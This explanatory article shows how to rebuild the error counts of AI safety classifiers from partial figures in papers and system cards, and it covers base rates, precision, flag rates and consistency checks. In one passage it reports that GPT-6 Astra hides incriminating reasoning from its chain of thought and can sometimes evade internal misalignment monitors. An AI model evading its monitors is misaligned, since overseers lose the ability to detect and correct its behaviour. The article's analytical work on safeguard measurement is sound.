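# Reconstructing the error rates of AI safety classifiers from partly reported results

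## The four counts behind a safety classifier's error rates

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks exchanges between people and an AI model and flags what looks harmful. AI companies use these classifiers mainly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious misuse. A classifier can mistakenly flag something harmless or let something harmful through. Several rates describe how often each error happens, and all of them are calculated from the same four counts. Developers often publish only some of the rates, so a reader who wants the others has to reconstruct the counts.

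### What a flag does and what a mistake costs

Safety classifiers go by several names. A misuse classifier recognises forbidden requests or answers, and a refusal filter is one that blocks the answer when it raises a flag. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. For an AI agent, the interaction includes the emails it opens, the web pages it visits and the tools it calls. Error rates are calculated the same way for all these systems, but the consequences of a flag vary considerably.

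Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that reroutes a request from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 5, when a classifier fires on it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 run on everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

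Other designs run a second check before they block an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in which a test that needs very little computing checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower and better classifier. A false positive in the first test uses a little extra computing, but if the second classifier makes the same mistake, the user doesn't get an answer.

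A false positive usually causes that loss, as when a nurse who asks about toxins gets a refusal or a weaker model. A false negative may do no harm, or it may help someone build a weapon. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

The two errors also trade off against each other. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a request is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. A high catch rate is therefore easy to achieve on its own, and it doesn't show whether the product is usable.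 Even a filter that blocks every request catches 100% of the harmful ones.

### The table and its rates

Counting a classifier's errors requires a reference standard, which is a procedure for deciding which items are really harmful, such as human review or labels from another model. Each item then has two labels, one from the classifier and one from the reference standard, and falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it does not flag. The counts of these four categories make up the confusion matrix, or 2×2 table.

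Suppose 1,000,000 exchanges pass through a classifier and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and 410 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (TP) | 410 (FP) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 10 (FN) | 999,490 (TN) | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The split between harmful and harmless is invented, but the 500 flags per million are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% when they ran their filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

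| Rate | What it measures | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are harmful | (TP+FN)/total | 100/1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP/(TP+FN) | 90/100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP/(FP+TN) | 410/999,900 = 0.041% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless items that it leaves alone | TN/(FP+TN) = 1 − FPR | 99.959% |
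| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP/(TP+FP) | 90/500 = 18% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged items that are harmless | TN/(FN+TN) | 999,490/999,500 = 99.999% |
| Flag rate | Share of all items that the classifier flags | (TP+FP)/total | 500/1,000,000 = 0.05% |

Most confusion about these figures comes from their denominators. In the example, 82% of the 500 flags are false, but the false-positive rate is 0.041%. Both percentages have the same numerator, the 410 harmless exchanges that were flagged. The denominator is all flagged exchanges for the first and all harmless exchanges for the second, so the two differ by a factor of 2,000. If a press release gives a percentage for "false positives" without a denominator, it could be either one.

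Papers also use different terms for the same error rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses "false alarm risk" for the false-positive rate and "missed detection risk" for one minus the sensitivity.

A high negative predictive value can be misleading. In the example it is 99.999%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.99% on the same traffic.

### Why a tiny false-positive rate goes with low precision

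A classifier that wrongly flags only one in 2,400 harmless exchanges is very accurate, but in the example more than four out of five of its flags are wrong. This is because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1, so the classifier raises about four false flags for every harmful exchange, and at most one correct flag.

The formula makes the dependence explicit:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

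The same thing is easier to follow in odds. Before the classifier has run, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by FPR. Here the ratio is about 2,195, so the odds rise to roughly 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18%. For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio has to equal the initial odds against harm. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime, gives the required ratio as 99 when the prevalence is 1%. At the example's prevalence of 0.01%, the required ratio is 9,999, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need an FPR of about 0.009% to reach it.

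Medical researchers have known this for decades. A textbook chapter, *Binary diagnostic tests*, uses data from the Million Women Study, in which 122,355 women had a mammogram and 726 of them turned out to have breast cancer within a year. Mammography detected 629 of the cancers (86.6%) and had a specificity of 96.8%. There were also 3,885 false positives, so only 13.9% of the women with a positive result had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 10%, that figure would have been 75%.

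Detectors of AI misuse behave the same way. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of benign interactions through. When one interaction in a thousand is an attack, 47.4% of its interventions are correct. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured the effect with real detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which means it had an 87.9% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless case, compared with 50% for guessing. With attacks at 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

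This is not visible in test sets, because they contain so many harmful examples. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the example's classifier has a precision above 99.9%, with the same sensitivity and FPR that give 18% in traffic. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, because misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues instead recompute precision at a stated prevalence, as does *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents.

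This recomputation assumes that sensitivity and FPR stay the same when the prevalence changes. That is a reasonable first approximation, but it can fail badly. The FPR is an average over all harmless traffic, so it depends on how much of that traffic looks suspicious. When Abbasi and colleagues kept attacks at 2% and changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, the same detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

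### Three free numbers

The table has four cells, but once the total is known, any three of them determine the fourth. It therefore has three free numbers. Prevalence, sensitivity and FPR are a convenient choice, because each can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the other two are, and together they rebuild every cell:

- TP = total × prevalence × sensitivity
- FN = total × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)
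- FP = total × (1 − prevalence) × FPR
- TN = total × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

Other sets of three figures usually work too. Prevalence, flag rate and precision determine all four counts in the example's table. At 18% precision, the 500 flags consist of 90 true positives and 410 false positives. Since there are 100 harmful exchanges and 90 were flagged, the other 10 are misses.

The three figures must be independent, meaning that none can be calculated from the others. Specificity, for example, adds nothing to a report that already gives the FPR. A less obvious example is precision, recall and F1, which machine-learning papers often report together. F1 (0.30 in the example) is the harmonic mean of the other two, so the three count as only two figures and are not enough to fill in the table.

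Very different tables can fit the same two independent figures. For instance, a report might give a sensitivity of 90% and a flag rate of 0.05% on a million exchanges. The example fits these figures, with an FPR of 0.041% and a precision of 18%. A table with 500 harmful exchanges, of which the classifier catches 450 and misses 50, plus 50 false positives, also fits, but its FPR is 0.005% and its precision is 90%. The report gives no reason to prefer one table to the other.

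*Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) makes the corresponding point about medical studies that readers usually can't rebuild the table from sensitivity and specificity alone, because they also need to know how many of the subjects were ill. For AI misuse, the equivalent is the prevalence of misuse in real traffic, which is hard to measure because doing so means looking for harm that the classifier missed.

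### Too little data and missing information

Even a complete table comes from a finite sample, and another sample would have given slightly different counts. This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

The most important case for safety claims is a test in which nothing went wrong. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no events occur, setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit on the event's rate. This limit is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients.

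Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.57% on prompts of that kind. This limit holds only if the trials are roughly independent, and 520 rewordings of one request amount to far fewer than 520 independent trials. Kaur also requires that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use.

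If a developer runs a classifier on 1,000 harmless requests and it flags none of them, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the FPR. In the million-exchange example, that would allow up to 3,000 false positives and a precision as low as 3%. The test therefore can't show whether the classifier's flags would be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. To lower the limit to the example's 0.041%, the developer would need to run about 7,300 harmless requests with no flags.

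More testing solves that problem, but it does not help when the data are of the wrong kind. If reviewers check all 500 flagged exchanges and none of the others, they learn the precision exactly but nothing about the misses. With ten times the traffic, they would review ten times as many flagged exchanges, but the unflagged ones would still go unread. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows without limit, from identification problems, such as missing data, which remain. An ordinary confidence interval covers only statistical imprecision. As *Binary diagnostic tests* warns, it does not account for bias from a study's design, conduct or analysis.

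Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions confine it to a range that is narrower than the logically possible one but wider than a single value. That range is the identified set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes it as every value that could have produced the observed data under the assumptions made. In the report with 90% sensitivity and a 0.05% flag rate, the identified set for precision includes both 18% and 90%, and simple algebra gives its limits. Stronger assumptions shrink the set but give others less reason to believe the result, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

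A Bayesian analysis also assigns probabilities to the values within the range. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the unknown value before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown value with 95% posterior probability, if one accepts the model and the prior.

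Choosing a prior is difficult even for an analyst who wants to assume nothing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when no events have occurred. After 1,000 trials with no events, for example, a uniform prior puts the upper 95% limit at 0.30%, in line with the rule of three, while the Jeffreys prior, which places more weight near 0 and 1, puts it at 0.19%. This gap closes as further event-free trials bring both limits towards zero. When the information is missing altogether, two analysts' posteriors can still differ however much data arrives.

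## What AI developers publish about their classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their classifiers in research papers and in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Some figures give the share of harmful test requests that a system stops. Others give the share of real traffic that it flags, or only the change in a rate since the last version. Each fills in a different part of the 2×2 table. Readers often have to reconstruct the false-positive rate, but some documents give that rate and leave out another figure.

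### Catch rates on harmful requests

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 model reports that a monitor for biological risks blocked 98.7% of a set of unsafe conversations from red-teamers, testers who try to get harmful answers out of a model. Every conversation in that set was harmful, so the figure is a sensitivity, or catch rate, and covers only the "harmful" column of the table.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave a similar figure for an Anthropic filter. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as it is generated. They ran 5,681 attempts to get around a version that guards against chemical-weapons requests. The model with classifiers stopped over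 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers stopped 14%.

The 95% combines the effects of the model's own refusals and the two classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%, so they stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model would have answered (1 − 5/86). This is close to 95% only because the model refused so few attempts by itself. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests by itself and adding classifiers raised the total stopped to 95%, the classifiers would have stopped only half of the requests that the model would have answered.

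Sharma and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics that an unrestricted model's answers cover. Some of the "stopped" attempts may therefore have passed both classifiers and produced an answer that covered too few topics to count.

An attack success rate can also be mistaken for a miss rate. In a sample of queries from the red-teaming of an earlier prototype, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% once both classifiers were on. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the queries that got past safety training. The 0.5% success rate does not imply a sensitivity of 99.5%, because most of the queries would have failed without the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues give a success rate of about 1.4% for their best low-compute classifier on roughly 7,000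 red-team exchanges. That figure needs the same correction, which requires knowing how many of the exchanges contained a harmful answer.

For complete systems, Cunningham and colleagues use another measure, the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand red-team queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

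| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per thousand queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate request and answer classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

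These rates help to compare systems, but they can't be used to fill in a 2×2 table. The numerator leaves out an attack that gets answers to four questions, although the classifier missed it four times. The denominator counts every query a tester sent, including those that wouldn't have drawn out anything harmful. The counts are also very small. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, one in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the previous generation's 0.019.

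### Flag rates on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary users with 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The guarded system refused about 19 more of them than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The paper also reports on two filters with a wider scope, covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version refused about 1.74%.

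These figures are all flag rates, except the 0.38 points, which is an increase in a flag rate. Sharma and colleagues discuss them as false-positive rates, but the traffic includes whatever harmful requests people sent. To get a false-positive rate, someone would have to sort the 19 refused conversations into harmful and harmless, which would take an afternoon.

Mislabelling a flag rate as a false-positive rate matters more as classifiers improve. With the prevalence and sensitivity of the million-exchange example, correct flags make up 0.009% of traffic. If the classifier flags 44% of traffic, only about one flag in 4,900 is correct, so the flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate. If it flags 0.38%, 2.4% of flags are correct, and if it flags 0.05%, 18% are, as in the example. Treating every flag as a mistake overstates the false-positive rate only slightly, but it also implies a precision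 of zero, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often flagged users were doing something harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier runs on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. They correctly define the figure as the proportion of queries refused, but in their conclusion they call the result an improvement in the false-positive rate.

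They also compare the newer figure with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The older figure was an increase over the unguarded model, so it leaves out conversations that the classifiers flagged but the model would have refused anyway. It also counts conversations, whereas the newer one counts queries, and a long conversation has many chances to set off a classifier. If conversations averaged four queries and each refused conversation contained one flagged query, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.1% of queries.

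In the table above, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. Against that fairer baseline, the new system cut refusals by about a third, not seven-eighths. Two of their intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The final system's main advantages were that it needed much less computation and had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four.

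The paper also reports that the first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to the slower classifier. Dividing the overall flag rate by this one shows that the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. This measures how often the two stages' results differ, but not which result was correct. The whole system can't be more sensitive than its first stage, because a harmful exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful exchanges it received, the system would catch about 90%.

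### False-positive limits in the methods

Both Anthropic papers also contain false-positive figures where the researchers explain how they set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model's on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It could be at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and it could rise by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat.

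A threshold set on one collection of conversations can produce quite a different refusal rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues tuned both the last-generation system and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. On Anthropic's production traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the single classifier's 0.038%.

Measuring the actual false-positive rate requires items known to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filter on chemistry questions from WildChat that a language model had labelled benign, and on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU. They found that false positives increased more noticeably for chemistry than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their low-compute classifier flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers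 they compared it with.

Chemists have good reason to want these figures separately. If a filter flagged 0.05% of all traffic, and all its flags fell on chemistry questions, which made up 1% of traffic, it would flag 5% of chemistry questions. Although the overall rate would look excellent, a chemist who asked twenty questions a day would be interrupted about once a day on average.

### What developers count as a false positive

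In a document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines "false positives" more narrowly than usual, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". It says in the same passage that it chose a wider safety margin because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, so the classifiers will still block some benign or borderline uses.

Anthropic intends those blocks, so its definition, read literally, does not count them as false positives, even though the person who sent a harmless request is still blocked. A developer could widen the margin, block more harmless requests and still truthfully report fewer false positives. Anyone who puts the reported figure into the "harmless" column of a 2×2 table will underestimate how much harmless traffic the classifier blocks.

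Whether a request is harmless can also depend on who sends it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, with standard access, completed 2.4% of legitimate security tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI's policy puts much of this help off limits to people it hasn't vetted, so under that policy their failed requests are correct refusals, though a security researcher without special access would call them false positives.

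### Changes without a starting point

Some published figures only compare a system with an earlier one. Anthropic reports that an update to Fable 5 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The rate could have fallen from 10% of biology queries to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. The 85% figure also covers all fallbacks, including any that the classifier got right.

Other comparisons include no numbers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This roughly ranks the three models but doesn't show how far apart they are. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it warned that a new classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The warning is useful to programmers, but nobody can calculate a rate from it.

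A change in the number of flags a monitor raises is hard to interpret, even when the developer reports its size. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour, such as an AI agent transferring sensitive data without permission. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour, or that the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

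OpenAI has evidence for both explanations, better behaviour and missed cases. In its other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI also found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors of this kind read, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to. Given the alignment tests, better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop, but it is impossible to tell from the flags alone how much of the drop remains after allowing for missed cases.

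### Reports that give both error rates

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also describes a two-tier monitor for misuse. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if the risk is high. The first tier detects only the topic, so most of the conversations it flags are probably innocent. Only the combined result of both tiers corresponds to the 2×2 table of a filter that blocks answers.

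OpenAI evaluates the two tiers together on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. Some are borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, some come from the company's own investigators, and others are synthetic examples of behaviour it hasn't seen in use. The set is good for finding weaknesses, but error rates measured on it don't carry over to ordinary traffic, where borderline cases are much rarer. OpenAI makes the same point about another of its test sets, which it built around cases that earlier models handled badly.

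The card has a fuller set of rates for the model's own refusals on biology, without the monitor. OpenAI tests severe and benign requests separately, which gives a reader both columns of the table. SecureBio, an external biosecurity organisation, also tested the two kinds of request separately, using its BioTIER benchmark on a version of Astra with safeguards on.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
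|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone | Severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, model alone | Benign requests not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio | Requests marked for refusal that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio | Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, better protection against dangerous requests came with more refusals of benign ones. In OpenAI's test, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while over-refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In SecureBio's test, refusals of dangerous requests rose by 17 percentage points, while refusals of benign ones rose from about 1% to 4.7%. If OpenAI had published only the catch rates, Astra would have looked better than Sol in every way.

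Both rates are also enough to calculate the likelihood ratio, which on SecureBio's figures fell from about 66 for Sol to about 18 for Astra. If 1% of biology requests deserved refusal, about 40% of Sol's refusals would be correct and about 15% of Astra's. These estimates are pessimistic for everyday use because BioTIER's benign prompts include some borderline ones. Astra still refuses more of the dangerous requests, and a developer who fears a catastrophe may think that worth the extra false alarms.

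The 99.8% and 82.9% results can both be correct, because OpenAI and SecureBio used different prompts, decided separately which ones a model should refuse, and scored the answers differently. SecureBio counted full blocks and answers with no real substance as refusals, while OpenAI counted any safe answer as a success. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it moved away from training models either to help or to refuse because a model can safely answer some biology questions in outline but not in detail. A safe outline doesn't clearly fit either category in a table with only two outcomes, so "handled safely" is not quite the same as "flagged".

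A single figure for a whole system can also hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test with requests for help in evading screening. Every version with production safeguards refused them all, but an early version of the model rarely refused when the biology classifiers were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request without the classifiers. The protected system's refusal rate was 100% before and after the change, so readers could not have told from it that the refusals had at first depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

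Published rates also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that model cards show how safeguards performed only at launch. SecureBio now runs its 542 prompts regularly on models from ten developers and publishes the shares of hazardous prompts refused and benign prompts answered. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%, so its false-positive rate on that set fell from about 63% to about 43%.

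### The figures side by side

The table below sorts the main figures by what they measure. Its last column lists what a reader would still need to rebuild the 2×2 table for real traffic.

| Pattern | Report | Figure | Measured on | Denominator | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | OpenAI, o3 card | 98.7% blocked | Red-team conversations | Unsafe conversations | FPR, prevalence |
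| Catch rate | Sharma and colleagues | Over 95% stopped | 5,681 test attacks | Attacks that work on an unrestricted model | FPR, prevalence |
| Flag rate | Sharma and colleagues | 44% (prototype), 1.74% (improved) | Claude.ai traffic | All traffic | Precision, prevalence |
| Flag rate | Sharma and colleagues | Up 0.38 points | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | All sampled conversations | Unguarded model's refusal rate, precision, prevalence |
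| Flag rate | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | All queries | Precision, prevalence |
| Relative change | Anthropic, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Company tests | Fallbacks before the update | Starting rate, precision, prevalence |
| Relative change | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | About half as many flags | Over 54,000 coding tasks | Flags on GPT-5.6 Sol | Starting rate, precision, prevalence |
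| Both error rates | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% of severe requests handled safely, 2.2% of benign ones over-refused | Synthetic, red-team and production prompts | Severe and benign prompts separately | Prevalence, FPR on ordinary traffic |
| Both error rates | SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% of dangerous requests refused, 4.7% of benign ones | BioTIER prompts | Dangerous and benign prompts separately | Prevalence, FPR on ordinary traffic |

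No row gives the prevalence of misuse in real traffic or the classifier's precision. The o3 row also lacks a false-positive rate. For Anthropic's filters, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, and for GPT-6 Astra, two separate tests measured the false-positive rate on difficult prompts.

Sharma and colleagues' paper gives both a catch rate and, in effect, a flag rate for its chemical weapons filter, like the hypothetical report with 90% sensitivity and a 0.05% flag rate. The catch rate comes from attacks that the researchers built to defeat safeguards, while the flag rate comes from 5,000 conversations with ordinary users of Claude.ai. Anyone who combines the two rates has to assume that the filter catches real misuse about as often as it caught the test attacks. Real misuse could be easier to catch, because few people disguise their requests as carefully as a red-teamer does,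 or harder, because those who do may use methods that the test set didn't contain.

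## Solving for the missing counts, or bounding them

Some partial reports contain enough figures to rebuild the whole 2×2 table with algebra. Most leave at least one count undetermined, in which case the same algebra gives a range of possible values. In both cases, the figures have to describe the same items.

### Exact recovery

Each rate is a fraction of counts, so it gives a linear equation in those counts. For example, a precision of 75% means TP = 0.75 × (TP + FP), or three true positives for every false positive. The total and three independent rates give four equations, enough to find the four counts.

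Kabali's *Recover Diagnostic Test Accuracy Counts from Reported Accuracy Measures* documents diagcounts, a package for the statistical language R that solves these equations. The method comes from *System of Linear Equations to Derive Unreported Test Accuracy Counts for Meta-Analysis* (Xie, Wang and Antony, 2025). The user enters the total and whichever rates a study reports. In one of Kabali's examples, 160 people took a test whose sensitivity, precision and negative predictive value were all 75%. The first two rates make TP three times FN and three times FP, and the third makes TN three times FN. The ratio TP:FN:FP:TN is therefore 3:1:1:3, which gives 60 true positives, 20 false negatives, 20 false positives and 60 true negatives.

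Medical researchers need these methods because they pool counts from many studies, and many studies print only rates. Taylor, in *What if neither sensitivity nor specificity is reported?*, lists ten sets of figures that complete a table. One of them contains neither of the two usual error rates, only the total, the prevalence and the two predictive values:

sensitivity = precision × (1 − prevalence − NPV) / (prevalence × (1 − precision − NPV))

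NPV is the negative predictive value. In the million-exchange example, where the precision is 18% and the prevalence is 0.01%, the formula gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. It fails only when the classifier's flags are no better than chance, because the precision then equals the prevalence, the NPV equals one minus the prevalence, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### What rounding does to the answer

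Developers round the rates they publish, so the recovered counts are seldom whole numbers. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine gives an example with 205 patients where the equations produce 67.6 true positives and 2.1 misses. These round to 68 and 2, and the reader can check that all four rounded counts, including false positives and true negatives, still add up to 205.

Rounding leaves more uncertainty when a reported rate is close to 0% or 100%. In *What if the sensitivity or specificity is also not reported?*, Taylor calculates a specificity of 37% for a study of 269 patients, 16 of them with a heart condition, that reports a sensitivity of 94% and an NPV of 99%. But a sensitivity of 94% means the test missed one of the 16 patients, and any number of true negatives from 66 to 198 would then give an NPV that rounds to 99%. The specificity could therefore be anywhere from 26% to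 78%.

The problem is even worse for safety classifiers, because their NPV is almost always close to 100%. In the million-exchange example it is 99.999%, rounded to three decimals. Combined with the prevalence and the sensitivity, that rounded figure allows any FPR from 0% to 33%, whereas using the precision instead of the sensitivity narrows the range to between 0.039% and 0.043%. A reader should therefore rerun the calculation at both ends of the rounding interval before trusting a recovered rate.

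Sometimes a reader can recover exact counts from rounded figures but still can't calculate the FPR. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 harmful prompts and an unstated number of harmless ones, and reports a recall of 93% and a precision of 88%. The recall means there were 93 true positives and 7 misses. There must have been exactly 13 false positives, because with 12 the precision would round to 89%, and with 14 it would round to 87%. But the FPR also depends on the number of true negatives, which the reader can't work out without knowing how many harmless prompts there were.

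| Harmless items | TP | FN | FP | TN | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 13 | 87 | 13% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 7 | 13 | 987 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| 10,000 | 93 | 7 | 13 | 9,987 | 0.13% | 99.8% |

Recall and precision are the same in every row, because neither involves the true negatives.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, includes the true negatives. The classifier made 20 mistakes (7 misses and 13 false positives), so the total number of items is 20 / (1 − accuracy). A reported accuracy of 98.2% puts the total between 1,082 and 1,142, and the FPR between 1.25% and 1.32%. If the developer had rounded the accuracy to 98%, the FPR could be anywhere from 1.05% to 1.86%. Accuracy is useful here for estimating the number of true negatives, even though machine-learning researchers often, and rightly, dismiss it as a measure of quality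 when one class is rare.

### Checking whether the figures fit together

The search that left only 13 false positives can also expose errors. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) turned it into a general test in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. For a test set with known numbers of positive and negative items, their method tries every possible number of true positives and works out which numbers of true negatives would give the reported scores, allowing for rounding. If no pair of counts fits all the scores, the scores can't have come from that test set.

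The software for this, *mlscorecheck* (2023), needs the scores, their rounding error and a description of the experiment. It handles 20 common scores. In one example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, three scores given to four decimals were consistent with only two possible tables, which differed by one true negative.

A failed check proves that either a score or the description of the experiment is wrong, because the check involves no statistics. Scores that pass may still come from a different procedure than the one the reader assumes, according to the mlscorecheck documentation.

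Fazekas and Kovács used an early version of the test to work out unreported denominators. Researchers who train software to trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina use a standard set of rectangular images, in which about 30% of the pixels lie outside the visible disc of the eye. Those pixels are easy negatives, so including them raises both specificity and accuracy. Most papers don't state whether their scores include them. When Fazekas and Kovács checked scores from 100 papers against both possibilities, about 30% of the scores fitted neither, and each of the others fitted exactly one. Padding a safety test with obviously harmless prompts would raise a classifier's specificity and accuracy in the same way.

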